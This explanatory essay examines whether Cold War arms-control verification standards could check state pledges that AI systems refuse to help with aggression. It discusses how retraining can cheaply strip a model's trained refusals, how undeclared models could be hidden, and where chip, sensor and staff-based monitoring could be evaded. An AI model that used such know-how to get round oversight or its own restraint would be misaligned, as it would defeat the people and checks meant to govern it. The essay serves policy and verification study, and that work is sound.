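# Effective verification from arms control, applied to AI commitments against aggression

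## What an AI commitment against aggression would promise

In an anti-aggression commitment, a state promises that its artificial intelligence (AI) systems are built to refuse to plan, start or carry out aggression against other countries. This would be a form of arms control, in which rival states accept limits on weapons or their use to make war less likely or less destructive. Arms control agreements have often included some means of checking compliance, because a state that relies on a false promise can end up worse off than one that received no promise. During the Cold War, the United States came to judge its treaties by a standard called effective verification, which required the ability to detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the violator its benefit. It is an open question whether a promise about how AI systems behave could meet that standard.

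As of late 2026, no state has made a verified commitment of this kind. The nearest things to one are a research proposal about American AI systems and an understanding between the US and Chinese presidents, which an American official described to a television channel.

### Models, weights and specifications

The systems covered are mostly large language models and the software agents that run on them. A model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very long list of numbers, called its weights. Developers set the weights by training the model rather than by hand. They run it on huge quantities of text and other data, measure how far its output falls from the output they wanted, adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeat. The result is a set of files. Anyone who has those files and enough chips can copy the model, change it, or run it in a building that no foreigner knows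 about.

Changing how a model responds usually means training it further. This takes far less computing power than building the model did, because the weights already contain most of the model's abilities and the new training only has to change its responses. Developers routinely retrain models to add a skill or fix a fault, and they can add or remove a refusal in the same way.

Models mostly learn to refuse requests late in training. The early and most expensive stage produces a model that can continue almost any text, including a plan of attack. Developers then train it towards a written description of the behaviour they intend, called a model specification or "model spec" (some companies call a similar document a constitution). One common technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate or compare the model's answers and further training makes the preferred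 kinds of answer more likely. A developer might specify that the model should decline to help build a biological weapon, and if the training works, the model declines. But the model's behaviour comes from its weights and can differ from what the developer specified.

### The proposal to write sovereignty into specifications

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026), two researchers at AI policy institutes, give a concrete version of the idea. They are concerned about preventive war. If the United States were about to acquire AI far more capable than anyone else's, its rivals might fear for their survival as states and attack before it did. Patell and Guest call what these rivals would fear "trampling", and they look for ways the United States could credibly rule it out.

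One of their measures is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications of American AI systems and train the systems accordingly. The new step would be putting this pledge in an engineering document. As they point out, the United States has already pledged to respect sovereignty in the United Nations Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué, its 1972 joint statement with China.

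Patell and Guest describe a modest form and an ambitious one. In the modest form, the specification signals intent, which has some value even if American officials could easily bypass it. The government could strengthen the signal with a public process for changing the specification, audits whenever someone removes the guarantee, and tight limits on who may use a version without it. In the ambitious form, every American AI system would always respect sovereignty and refuse to help the government violate it. Patell and Guest doubt that this is technically possible at present, and are unsure whether it would be desirable if it were. An anti-aggression commitment is closer to the ambitious form, because a state that promises its systems will refuse to help with aggression is making a factual claim about those systems.

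An anti-aggression commitment is also broader than what Patell and Guest propose. Trampling means threatening another state's existence, but aggression also includes seizing an island or a border province, which the victim would survive. Their proposal is for the United States alone, whereas any state could make an anti-aggression commitment, or two rivals could exchange them. Patell and Guest also use "restraint" for a strategy that a government adopts, while here it means an AI system's trained disposition to refuse.

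Restraint in that sense leaves a model's abilities intact. Patell and Guest distinguish guarantees about capabilities (the system cannot do something) from guarantees about propensities (the system will not do it, even when its operator asks). A model with restraint might still know how to plan an amphibious landing. This makes the promise attractive to a state considering it, since the state can keep using the same model to plan its defence. It is also the problem for the other state, because only the model's refusal prevents that skill from being used to plan an attack.

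The promise would be difficult to draft. The UN General Assembly defined aggression in 1974 as, roughly, the use of armed force by one state against the sovereignty, territorial integrity or political independence of another. Governments that use force seldom accept that this describes their actions. The United States justified its 2025 air strikes on Iran's nuclear programme partly as a contribution to another nation's self-defence, and Patell and Guest observe that a government could use similar reasoning to justify an attack made possible by AI. A model trained to refuse aggression would have to decide whether a request counts as aggression, often based only on what its operators have told it.

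Definitions written for older kinds of war may not help much. A 2014 American bill that never became law defined a "significant armed conflict" as a combat operation that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week. Patell and Guest note that a first strike with AI-derived weapons might involve no human service members and end much sooner.

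A model that refuses every request to plan an attack might still help indirectly, by doing the research behind a weapon that people later use in one or by helping to build a successor that doesn't refuse. A promise that ignores indirect help would leave significant gaps, but one that covers it could stop AI systems from assisting with large areas of useful science, a drawback that Patell and Guest think might be prohibitive. They sketch a rule under which a system helps to build a successor only if the successor carries the same guarantee. They expect this rule to be extremely hard to implement and also dangerous, since developers need to be able to correct a model whose goals turn out wrong.

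The promise would also have to specify whose systems it covers. States make treaties, but in the United States companies build the most capable models. The Pentagon buys from these companies. Patell and Guest cite awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million. Foreign governments may not distinguish much between the companies' models and the state's. After a program from Google's AI company DeepMind reached superhuman strength at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers wrote about the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. A commitment limited to models that a defence ministry owns would probably reassure very few people.

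### Three claims inside one promise

However a state words it, the promise contains three separate claims of fact:

- The approved model refuses. The model that the state has put forward for inspection really does decline to take part in aggression, including when someone disguises the request.
- The fielded model is the approved one. The weights running in headquarters and weapons are the weights that the inspectors examined, and nobody has retrained them since.
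- No other model exists. The state has no capable system, hidden or undeclared, that lacks the restraint.

Patell and Guest divide the American case in much the same way. Rivals would have to believe that the highly capable systems they know about have no propensity to trample, and that no others exist. In a footnote, they add that the United States might also have to show that nobody had altered the model afterwards, because anyone with access to the weights can cheaply undo trained refusals. They think all of this would be difficult to verify.

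The claims can fail independently. Suppose foreign inspectors question a state's military planning model for weeks and never get it to help with an invasion. Their finding covers only that set of weights. If an engineer retrains a copy the following week and installs it at headquarters, the finding is still true, but the state has broken its promise. The state could also keep the approved model everywhere the inspectors can visit and run a different one elsewhere. Conversely, proof that every computer in the general staff runs the approved weights gives little assurance if the model will plan an invasion once someone calls it an exercise.

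Each claim therefore needs a different kind of evidence. Testing can help show whether a model refuses. A computer can easily compare two sets of weights to see whether they are identical, but the inspector must be able to trust the machine reporting the result. To show that no other model exists, a state would have to open much of its computing infrastructure to inspectors, and even then they would be trying to prove a negative.

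The approved model is not enough, because although its restraint can stop an officer who types in an unlawful request, the institution that holds the weights can retrain it. Some nuclear weapons carry electronic locks with the same weakness. These locks, called permissive action links, prevent anyone from firing the weapons without authorisation. Patell and Guest cite them as a precedent for building limits into weapons, but add that they constrain individuals and leave the military as a whole free to launch.

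### Limits on objects and limits on behaviour

Nuclear treaties have mostly limited objects, such as missiles, launchers and warheads. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives the example of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but permitted the SS-25, although the two looked the same from the outside. Their warheads were arranged differently and so gave off different patterns of neutrons. Experts built a detector that could tell the missiles apart without much disruption to the base. A physical measurement could therefore settle which missile was present, and trained people on either side could check the reading.

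A limit on behaviour restricts what a state does with things it is allowed to keep. China, for example, has pledged since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first. Inspecting a Chinese warhead could not confirm the pledge, because the warhead would be the same whether China meant to strike first or to retaliate. Outsiders can draw inferences from how China deploys its forces, but the pledge concerns a future decision.

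An anti-aggression commitment is an awkward mixture of a commitment about behaviour and one about an object. The disposition behind the behaviour is supposed to reside in the AI's weights, which an inspector could in principle copy, test and compare. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, hold that AI has no counterpart to the neutron detector, because no method can reliably reveal a harmful outcome before it happens. Much of the disagreement over verification is about how far having weights to inspect makes up for the lack of such a method.

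They list other differences, drawing on an article by the former secretary of state Henry Kissinger and the political scientist Graham Allison. Governments led the development of nuclear weapons, while private companies lead in AI. Nuclear weapons need heavy infrastructure, while AI is digital and advances in small laboratories and computing clusters. AI may also change substantially during negotiations. The point about small laboratories seems overstated for the largest models, which developers train in very large data centres, but it fits retraining fairly well.

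Arms controllers also separate monitoring from verification. Monitoring means collecting data, through satellite photographs of missile fields, receivers that pick up test signals, and inspectors' counts. Verification means judging from that data whether the other side is complying. This judgement can be simple for launchers, because an analyst compares a count with the number in the treaty, but it might be harder for AI systems. A state could have complete records of when a rival's chips were busy and still have to decide whether an unexplained week of heavy computing was a breach, a software update or a weather forecast.

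### Where diplomacy stood in late 2026

Arms control is itself in poor shape. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026, as Fujimoto and Benz record.

China's commerce ministry announced in September that China and the United States had held their first dialogue on AI during trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Later that month, during President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the governments agreed to establish a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gave November as the date of the next round. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after President Trump's preferred term for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid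 AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear what would count as an incident. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warned against letting dialogue drift towards global governance, as reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would use the dialogue to share testing methods and set up a direct alert channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared testing methods would at least be relevant to whether an approved model refuses. It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. Trump and Xi met on 19 November, but neither Bessent's remarks afterwards nor the Chinese report of the meeting mentioned a session.

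Bessent did announce something closer to a commitment on military AI. He told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should begin without them (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese state agency Xinhua reported that Xi called for AI to remain under human control, but its report mentions no agreement about military decisions (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, ed. Xiong, 2026). Even on Bessent's account, the promise is about who decides, so a president could order an invasion and have AI systems plan it without breaking it. Bessent also described no way to check whether either side was keeping the promise.

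Multilateral talks have produced less. A week-long UN conference in Geneva on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human control, ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed opening such negotiations. Before the week began, the United States and Russia looked set to oppose them, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons*. The conference decided by consensus, so one objection could block a text. Delegates accepted two more years of discussion, in which they will "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

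## The Cold War standard of effective verification

Verifying what Trump and Xi agreed about military AI would raise the question of how much checking is enough. American officials argued over that question about missiles for two decades. Krass (1985), in *Verification*, a book for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), traces the argument to the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), the US-Soviet negotiations over limits on long-range nuclear weapons between 1969 and 1979. Some earlier agreements between the two countries, such as the 1963 ban on atmospheric nuclear tests, had been easy to monitor from a distance. For others, such as the ban on nuclear weapons in space, verification had seemed unimportant. SALT dealt with weapons that both sides valued and owned in large numbers, and senators wanted to know what would happen if the Soviet Union cheated.

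### From "adequate" to "effective"

President Richard Nixon told his SALT delegation that an agreement had to be adequately verifiable. In 1977 Congress wrote "adequate verification" into the law governing the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. The House had suggested "effective", but the Senate thought "adequate" was less ambiguous. Krass reports that under Nixon, Gerald Ford and Jimmy Carter, the test was whether American intelligence would notice, in time for the United States to respond effectively, any cheating that posed a significant military risk or affected the strategic balance.

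This left room for some undetected cheating. Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, defended the allowance before the Senate in 1979 by describing a "double bind" for the Soviet Union. Cheating too small to detect would not matter militarily, so it would hardly be worth the political risk, while cheating large enough to matter would be detected in time for the United States to respond. The argument depends on the size of the arsenals, because when each side has thousands of warheads, a few dozen more change very little, and a programme large enough to change much is hard to hide.

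One senator told Brown that the word "adequately" bothered him, and suggested that Mrs Brown might be a little suspicious if her husband announced that he had been adequately faithful to her. Brown answered that in both cases "it would depend upon the alternative offered". Krass adds that the alternative in arms control is no agreement.

Brown belonged to what Krass, borrowing from an earlier analysis, calls the substantive school, which worried only about violations with military consequences. Legalists took every breach seriously because they thought a government that tolerated small ones would lose credibility when it objected to large ones. A "metaphysical" school wanted the Soviet Union to prove that it was not cheating at all. One member offered as a theorem that "We have never found anything that the Soviets have successfully hidden". This is true by definition, so it is not evidence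 about Soviet behaviour, and no monitoring system could satisfy people who reasoned this way.

Krass places Ronald Reagan's officials somewhere between the legalists and the metaphysicians. They revived the word "effective", which the Senate had turned down. Woolf (2011), in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a Congressional Research Service report, explains that they believed the Soviet Union might break treaty provisions even where this created no military danger, and that the United States would suffer politically if Moscow seemed to break treaties at will. Effective verification therefore had to catch militarily significant violations in time, as before, and also lesser ones that might call for a political response. Eugene Rostow, Reagan's first arms control director, said that the United States would no longer limit negotiations to what it could monitor from a distance, but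 would choose the limits it wanted and then work out how to verify them.

Conservatives outside government made the same argument. In *The Verification Issue*, the Heritage Foundation, a Washington think tank, listed assumptions that it thought had misled American policy. These included the beliefs that small secret gains were irrelevant and that being able to observe Soviet forces was much the same as being able to detect cheating.

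The administration dropped most of the extra strictness, however, once it had its own treaty to defend. At the Senate's 1988 hearings on the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles (the INF treaty), Paul Nitze, a veteran negotiator who had advised Reagan, gave the definition of effective verification that later officials repeated. Hafemeister, who worked on these treaties for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, writes in *Presidential Report to the Congress* that Nitze considered verification effective if the United States could detect a Soviet move beyond the treaty's limits "in any militarily significant way". The United States had to detect it early enough to respond effectively and "deny the other side the benefit of the violation".

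This is very close to the definition of the 1970s. Woolf finds that the two standards were quite similar in practice, particularly when officials testified in favour of a treaty. She quotes Nitze telling the Senate that he had high, though not perfect, confidence that the Soviet Union could not deploy a militarily meaningful force for any period without the United States getting some indication of it. The CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*, a file on monitoring the INF treaty, explains the president's phrase in much the same terms. Three years before Nitze testified, Krass had dismissed the change of word as little more than a semantic and symbolic device.

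Verification methods changed much more than the standard did. Under the INF treaty, American and Soviet inspectors visited bases on each other's territory and kept permanent watch outside one missile assembly plant in each country. The 1991 START treaty, which cut long-range nuclear forces, let inspectors arrive at short notice and count the warheads on a deployed missile.

James Baker, secretary of state under George H. W. Bush, restored part of the stricter reading at the START hearings in 1992. After repeating Nitze's definition, he added that the United States should also be able to detect "patterns of marginal violations that do not present immediate risk to U ...". A single marginal violation would not meet Nitze's condition of military significance, but a series might add up to a real advantage or show that a government was testing how much it could get away with.

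### Four tests in one sentence

Nitze's definition covers only militarily significant violations. Under it, a treaty is effectively verifiable only if the other side can detect such a violation, has time to respond, and can respond in a way that takes away what the violator gained.

A violation's military significance differs from its legal seriousness. Ifft (2014), in *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions*, distinguishes technical violations, such as a missed reporting deadline or a field commander's mistake, from a material breach under international law, which affects the object and purpose of a treaty. Nitze's test depends on a violation's effect on military forces, which people can disagree about even when they agree on the law.

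Putting a number on the threshold doesn't end the disagreement. In 1984 two researchers proposed a standard for a ban on producing plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. Under it, verification was adequate if it gave a reasonable chance of detecting secret production of more than a tenth of the American stockpile over ten years. That would let a cheater produce about 1% of the stockpile a year, which would hardly upset the balance between two enormous arsenals. But 1% was enough material for at least 1,000 weapons. Brown, by then out of office, warned that a president who defended such an allowance would probably end up on the front page of a newspaper.

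Krass thinks these disputes are really about military doctrine. Someone who believes that nuclear weapons are useful only for deterring their use by others can accept quite large hidden additions to an adversary's arsenal, provided their own side could still retaliate. Someone who believes that a lead in numbers brings political advantages has reason to worry about small additions. Krass nevertheless concludes, in the closing chapter of the SIPRI book, that military significance is the only workable threshold. He argues that a standard that treats all violations as equally important would not survive the political tension it helped to create.

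Detection is a matter of probability, and Woolf says that no treaty is "100% verifiable". The probability a government needs depends partly on whose point of view it takes. Krass observes that a state relying on a nuclear test ban might want a 90% chance of detecting a secret test, while a 30% chance might be enough to deter a state considering one. Calculation alone cannot settle which figure to use, because the answer depends on how hostile the two states are and what the cheater stands to gain or lose.

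Detection also takes time, because analysts have to compare sources and resolve contradictions before political leaders can call something a violation.

By Nitze's definition, an effective response must deny the violator the benefit of its violation. Even severe sanctions fail this test if the violator keeps its new weapons and the advantage they bring. Woolf's examples of responses include a diplomatic complaint, a change in one's own forces to offset the violator's gain, and withdrawal from the treaty. A complaint is quick but may achieve nothing, and building new forces can take years. Woolf also cautions that a treaty can be called verifiable whether or not the United States could or would respond to a violation. Ifft considers the response to violations probably the weakest part of verification regimes.

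The test of time can take the form of an inequality:

detection delay + response time < time the violation needs to pay off

The detection delay runs from the start of the violation until the other side discovers it. Response time covers both choosing a response and carrying it out. The right-hand side is the response window, which closes when a response can no longer deny the violator the benefit of the violation. Suppose a secret missile programme takes eight years to produce usable weapons and the rival needs three years to respond. The rival must discover the programme within its first five years. If the programme took only two years, even immediate detection would come too late, because the response alone takes three.

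Governments can shorten the detection delay with better sensors and quicker analysis, and shorten the response by keeping a production line ready. Negotiators can lengthen the window by banning a preparatory step, such as flight-testing, so that a cheater has to break the rules long before it has anything to deploy.

Brown used reasoning of this kind in April 1979, after the United States had lost two listening posts in Iran that it needed to monitor Soviet missiles. He estimated, the New York Times reported, that the country would need about a year to regain the ability to adequately verify the coming SALT II treaty. He suggested that the gap would not be decisive because the Soviet Union would need a "period of years" to complete work that might violate the pact. On these estimates, the United States could restore its monitoring in time to respond.

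The inequality applies less clearly to Baker's marginal violations. Each one gains the violator little by itself, so it is hard to say when the window opens or closes. A government watching for them has to look for a trend and decide when it has become dangerous.

### Monitoring from outside

During the 1970s the United States relied almost entirely on national technical means for detection. These are a state's own equipment for monitoring another state from outside its territory. Woolf lists photographic satellites, radar installations and electronic surveillance. Both superpowers would have operated these systems even without a treaty, because they needed the intelligence.

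*SALT II* (1979), by Milburn and Watman of Ohio State University, describes what the verification equipment of the time could do. The newest satellites could approach a resolution of six inches to a foot from 100 miles up. Infrared sensors worked at night and could penetrate camouflage, though they gave a much coarser picture, and satellite radar could see through cloud. Radars on land and at sea tracked missile tests. Every deployed missile had its own radar signature, so a new type would stand out. Each method had weaknesses, but a cheater would have had to defeat several of them at once.

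National technical means worked only if the other side left them alone. In the SALT agreements of 1972, each government promised not to interfere with the other's systems and not to hide its own forces in ways that impeded verification, but the texts didn't specify which activities might impede it. SALT II, signed in 1979, banned deliberate denial of telemetry, the data that a missile transmits during a test flight, where this would impede verification. It did not specify which data verification required, so the country conducting the test could decide what to encode. START later removed most of that discretion by requiring the parties to exchange tapes of their telemetry and not to encrypt it.

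The treaties never defined national technical means either, although they defined some fairly obscure hardware in minute detail. According to the SIPRI book, this omission virtually guaranteed misunderstanding and friction, but neither side pressed for a clear definition.

Few other states had comparable equipment. Krass gives the example of the treaty against placing weapons of mass destruction on the seabed. The treaty entitles every party to observe suspicious activity, but only the two superpowers had the technology to reach the ocean floor, so other countries had to rely on what Washington or Moscow chose to tell them.

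Even a good photograph may not show which limit applies to a weapon. SALT II treated bombers that could carry long-range nuclear cruise missiles differently from bombers that could not, and the two might look alike. The treaty therefore required similar weapons under different limits to have "externally observable differences". New types needed "functionally-related observable differences", which are visible features tied to what the weapon can do. A structural change is harder to fake than a painted stripe, which a ground crew could remove overnight. Milburn and Watman point out that Soviet cruise missiles had different dimensions from ordinary bombs, so a bomber carrying them internally would need altered bomb-bay doors, which the United States could detect.

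Negotiators used counting rules for some differences that were harder to see. A missile might carry one warhead or several, each aimed at a different target, and a satellite could not see inside the nose cone. The negotiators agreed that once a country had tested a type of missile with multiple warheads, every missile of that type would count as having them. This could overstate how many missiles carried multiple warheads, but it was much easier to check whether a type had been tested that way than to check what each missile carried.

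Conversions caused more trouble. The Soviet SS-20, which SALT II did not limit, consisted of the first two stages of the three-stage SS-16, an intercontinental missile, and used an identical mobile launcher. This raised fears that the Soviet Union could secretly stockpile third stages and then turn many SS-20s into intercontinental missiles at once. This would have been a breakout, a violation completed before the other side can respond. To address this, the Soviet Union promised not to produce, test or deploy the SS-16. Milburn and Watman thought the danger negligible after that, because Soviet commanders would have had to rely on a missile whose most recent tests had all failed.

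They were less confident about the Backfire bomber. They conceded that skilful camouflage would probably hide changes that extended its range, so a limit on production had to compensate. No one could verify a cruise missile's range either, because its owner could trust it without testing it near full range. Retraining a permitted AI model is more like extending the bomber's range than building a new missile, since the violator starts with something it is allowed to have and the change may not be visible from outside.

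Krass expected verification to become harder. Weapons were becoming smaller, more mobile and able to perform several missions, and he warned that these changes could outpace monitoring technology. He thought the best remedy in many cases was to ban testing during development, while there was still something conspicuous to observe.

### The chance of escaping four times

Milburn and Watman quantified detection in the most favourable case, a secret programme to build an entirely new weapon. SALT II was to limit each side to 2,250 long-range missiles and bombers. To exceed the limit with a new type, the Soviet Union would have to go through research, development, testing, production and deployment. The United States had little ability to detect covert research, but Milburn and Watman rated its ability to detect the other four stages from fair to excellent.

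They assumed for the sake of argument that the chance of detection at each of those four stages was only 0.5, and said that the true figure was much better. The chance of escaping at any one stage is then also 0.5, and the chance of escaping at all four is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625,

or about 6%. A major weapons programme took at least ten years or so from research to deployment, so they concluded that the United States would very probably have timely warning.

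The 6% figure is the cheater's chance of escaping detection at every stage, including deployment, but the timing inequality depends on when detection comes. On the same assumptions, the chance that the United States has noticed something is 50% by the end of development, 75% by the end of testing and about 88% by the end of production. If detection during deployment comes too late to be useful, the cheater's chance of success is 12.5%, about twice the 6% figure. Milburn and Watman would reply that deployment was slow too, and that a new system took a long time to become operational.

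Multiplying the four probabilities is valid only if the stages are independent, meaning that hiding one stage doesn't change the chance of hiding the next. Milburn and Watman assume this without arguing for it. The stages may not be independent, because a government that has hidden the development of a missile has shown some talent for concealment, and the same blind spot in American intelligence might cover more than one stage. In the extreme case, a programme that escapes detection once always escapes it, and the cheater's chance stays at 50% however many stages there are. The Soviet Union's chance was probably well below that, because different equipment covered different stages, and a trick that hid a factory from satellites would not hide a test flight from radar.

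The calculation also covers only new weapons. A state that secretly deploys more missiles of a type it already has can skip development and testing, which removes two of the four opportunities for detection. Milburn and Watman conceded that the Soviet Union might deploy about 100 extra intercontinental missiles this way without being detected. That is less than 5% of the 2,250 limit, and they still considered verification more than adequate.

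This is partly because they consider verification adequate if timely discovery is likely enough to deter a significant violation, whereas Nitze's definition concerns what the United States could do after the violation had begun. The two definitions usually give the same result, but they can differ. A modest risk of discovery might deter a cautious government even if its rival had no good response ready, while a reckless government might go ahead with a violation even if its rival met all of Nitze's conditions. Milburn and Watman thought the Soviet leadership was cautious.

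They also argued that the United States needed only a reasonable suspicion to raise a question, not evidence that would satisfy a court, and that an evasive answer would itself be informative. Acting on suspicion shortens the detection delay but causes more false alarms. Like Baker thirteen years later, they were more interested in patterns and trends than in isolated events.

### Significant quantities and timeliness goals

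The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material from civil programmes to weapons, has set figures for both significance and time. The aim of inspection under its standard Non-Proliferation Treaty agreement is timely detection of the diversion of "significant quantities", and deterrence through the risk of early detection. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) recounts how an advisory group spent several years turning this aim into numbers. The group decided that it needed figures for the quantity, the detection time, the probability of detection and the probability of a false alarm. It submitted its estimates in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning inspections.

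The current *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022), revised for the first time since 2001, defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount of material that could be enough for a state to make a nuclear explosive, after allowing for losses in processing. For plutonium, this is 8 kilograms. For highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20% uranium-235, it is 25 kilograms of that isotope.

The IAEA's counterpart to the response window is the conversion time, the time a state would need to turn nuclear material into finished metal parts for a weapon. The agency estimates it for different starting materials. Its 2001 glossary, which Cochran quotes, also set timeliness goals for detecting an abrupt diversion, in which a state takes a significant quantity in a single action.

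| Starting material | Estimated conversion time | Timeliness goal (2001) |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same materials in unirradiated compounds and mixtures | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same materials in irradiated reactor fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Uranium with less than 20% uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

The IAEA also recognises protracted diversion, in which a state removes small amounts that eventually add up to a significant quantity. This is the nuclear equivalent of Baker's marginal violations, and measurement error makes it hard to detect. Cochran gives the example of a pilot plant that extracts plutonium from 80 tonnes of used reactor fuel a year. The fuel is about 1% plutonium, so about 800 kilograms of plutonium pass through the plant annually. If the accounts are uncertain by 0.5% to 1%, between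 4 and 8 kilograms, or half to one significant quantity, could go missing each year unnoticed. He estimates that at a large commercial plant, a state could divert a significant quantity undetected in about a month.

He also disputes the thresholds. In earlier work for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, he and his colleagues argued that the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium were about eight times too high. They estimated that a technically advanced state could make a small nuclear weapon with 1 kilogram of plutonium.

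Cochran's objection to the timeliness goals is the most relevant to Nitze's definition. He accepts the conversion time of 7 to 10 days for metal, noting that in 1945 Los Alamos must have finished the last uranium components of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. But the goal for detecting a diversion of that metal was one month, so inspectors could meet it and still arrive after the parts were finished. More frequent inspections would not solve the problem, he argues, because even ten days is too short for the agency's staff to prepare a report, its governing board to refer the matter to the UN Security Council, and diplomatic pressure to have any effect.

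These conversion times rest on deliberately pessimistic assumptions. The IAEA assumes that the state already has every facility it needs, has tested the processes and has built the non-nuclear parts of the weapon, and it leaves out the time for transport and final assembly. A less prepared state would take longer, giving its rivals more time. If a state had made all these preparations, response time alone could exceed the conversion time, and the inequality would fail even if inspectors discovered the diversion on the day it happened.

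## The case that the standard can be met by checking hardware and deployed models

Inspectors can keep accounts of plutonium because it is rare, radioactive and hard to make. Most researchers who believe states could verify AI agreements have chosen to count the specialised chips that train and run large models in the same way. These chips come from very few factories, and running large numbers of them requires buildings, cooling and a great deal of power.

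Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) examines the strongest verification system of each kind (for non-proliferation, for US-Russian arms limits and for test bans) and finds no known major failure. Weaker, earlier systems did fail. The IAEA at first concentrated on facilities that states had declared and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, and Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections. The record cannot include violations that nobody discovered.

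He argues that, with preparation, the obstacles to checking AI chips would be no greater than those nuclear negotiators have managed before. States may not want to disclose where their data centres are, for example, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. The preparation would involve developing ways to check chips without exposing their owners' secrets, and a limited first system that governments could tighten quickly. His argument covers the training of models on very large numbers of chips, but an anti-aggression commitment would also depend on what happens to a model after training.

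Most of the technology for this kind of checking does not exist yet. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that giving inspectors access can often substitute for it. Chips may one day report their own location in a way their owner cannot fake, but inspectors could already visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. This would take a great deal of political will, which Scher and Thiergart assume.

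Proponents of hardware checks would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centres, and this is easier because so few companies are involved in making them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Chips that left the factory before an agreement began are harder to trace.

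### Six layers of verification

The most detailed design is in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper mostly by researchers at RAND, an American research organisation. A state would declare its large data centres and what it ran on them, and the other side would check the declarations. The design covers "large-scale" computing, meaning thousands of high-end chips working for several months. Each of its six layers could in principle check every part of a declaration without the others.

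| Layer | What it could detect | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | A program or model that differs from the declared one | Early versions exist, but a state could probably defeat them |
| Taps on the network between chips | Data traffic that does not fit the declared work | Needs new devices and methods of analysis |
| Sensors for power, heat and similar signals | More computing than the declared work explains | Needs new devices and methods of analysis |
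| Whistleblower programmes | Violations that staff know about | Could start soon, with uncertain results |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent accounts of the work | Could start soon, with uncertain results |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites, secret projects and false declarations | In use already, with uncertain results |

The chip layer depends on secure boot and confidential computing. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software. Confidential computing lets a chip run an agreed program on encrypted data and sign the result, so an inspector could test a model without being able to steal it. NVIDIA, Huawei and other designers have built or announced versions of this, and Britain's AI Security Institute has tried some of them in a pilot with Anthropic.

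The security record of such features is mixed at best. Baker and colleagues note that a graduate student used a laptop to break a highly certified Intel security module in 2020. Engineers usually cannot fix a flaw in the silicon after manufacture, and replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. One government may also distrust any chip that the other's companies designed.

Taps and sensors avoid some of these problems because they sit outside the chips, where both governments can examine them. Inspectors would use the sensors' power readings to estimate how much computing a site has done, rerun random samples of the declared work on machines they trust, and check whether the declared work adds up to the total. If the power readings imply a million chip-hours and the declared work accounts for 950,000, the inspectors would ask about the other 50,000. But these estimates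 have error margins, and Baker and colleagues accept that small uses of a model could go undetected within them.

Research on network taps has progressed somewhat since then. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record everything that enters and leaves a cluster of chips, without needing a processor that both sides trust. Inspectors would still need a way to work out from these raw recordings whether the cluster did what its owner declared.

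The remaining layers rely on a large group being hard to keep quiet. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254. However, a few engineers could retrain an existing model, and a group that small is much less likely to leak.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 hardware mechanisms and found that those most useful for a treaty were also the least mature. Meters built into chips, for example, might take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. Ansari also argues that treaty hardware doesn't have to be tamper-proof. It may be enough that tampering leaves traces, as with the IAEA's seals and cameras. This fits the standard of effective verification, which never required making cheating impossible.

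### Why the weakest part decides

A verification regime is only as strong as its weakest part. Baker and colleagues apply this rule to the things a regime has to establish, which they call subgoals, and not to the layers. There are four:

- The declared work is what the chips really did.
- The declared work complied with the rules.
- The known data centres did no undeclared work.
- No hidden data centres exist.

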